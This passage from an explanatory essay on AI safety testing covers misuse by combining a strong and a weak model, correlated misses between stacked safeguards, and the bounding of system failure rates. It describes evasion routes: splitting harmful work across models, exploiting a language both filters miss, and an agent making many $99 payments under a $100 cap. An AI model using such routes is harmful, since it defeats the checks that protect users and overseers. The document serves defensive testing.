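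On one task, a pair of models succeeded in 43% of cases, while neither succeeded in more than about 3% alone. Some other pairs gained much less. In one of them, the weaker model succeeded about 25% of the time alone, and the pair succeeded 31% of the time. These models are now old, and another model graded the results, but the method does not depend on the particular models.

The strong model never produces anything harmful in this attack, so its developer could see it refuse a billion harmful requests and still underestimate the risk. The risk can also rise after release without any change to the model, because somebody else may release a better model to combine with it. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt therefore recommend testing combinations of models, both before and after release. Developers can't test every combination, so they will have to choose the pairs that seem most dangerous.

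### Safeguards that miss the same things

Developers also combine models for protection, for example by having one filter another's outputs. Suppose a model's safety training misses 1% of harmful requests, and the filter would also miss 1%. If the misses are independent, both safeguards fail on 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the requests, or 0.01%. More generally, if each safeguard misses a share p and the correlation between their misses is ρ, the share that both miss is

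p² + ρp(1 − p).

| Correlation between misses | Share that both miss | Harmful requests that get through, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 1,090 |
| 0.5 | 0.51% | 5,050 |
| 0.9 | 0.90% | 9,010 |
| 1 | 1% | 10,000 |

If two safeguards each miss 1% of harmful requests, even a correlation of 0.1 between their misses makes both miss the same request about 11 times as often as they would if the misses were independent. One shared weakness can make the correlation far higher. Suppose 0.9% of harmful requests use an obscure language that neither safeguard handles, and all other misses are independent. Each safeguard misses 1% overall, but about 0.9% of harmful requests get past both. If attackers learn of the weakness and use that language for half their requests, about half of what they send will get through.

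Two safeguards may share weaknesses if they come from the same pretrained model or learned from similar examples. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt cite work by Bommasani and colleagues suggesting that models have correlated failures, which become more serious when people deploy the models together.

To find how often harmful requests get past both safeguards, a developer must run both on the same requests. If none of about 30,000 harmful requests gets past both, the developer can conclude by the rule of three, with 95% confidence, that the combined rate is below 0.01%. Without such a test, the developer can assume only that the pair misses no more than the better safeguard alone, which here misses 1%.

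### When testing the parts is enough

Adding failure rates is safer than multiplying them. If a product can fail only when at least one of its parts fails, then

P(product fails) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ,

whether or not the failures are independent. Ten parts that each fail at most once in 10,000 uses give a product that fails at most once in 1,000.

The developer must have measured each part's failure rate on the kinds of input that part receives inside the product. Grok's old instructions broke this condition because they changed the model's input. The product must also be unable to fail when every part meets its specification. In the sepsis experiment, the finished program could have missed patients even if every programmer had completed the assigned piece correctly.

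These conditions are easier to meet when ordinary software enforces a simple limit. If a payment system rejects every payment above $100, testers can check that rule without predicting what any model will try to do. They must still make sure that an agent can't bypass the payment system and that the limit covers the harm they want to prevent. For example, an agent could still make a thousand payments of $99 under this rule.
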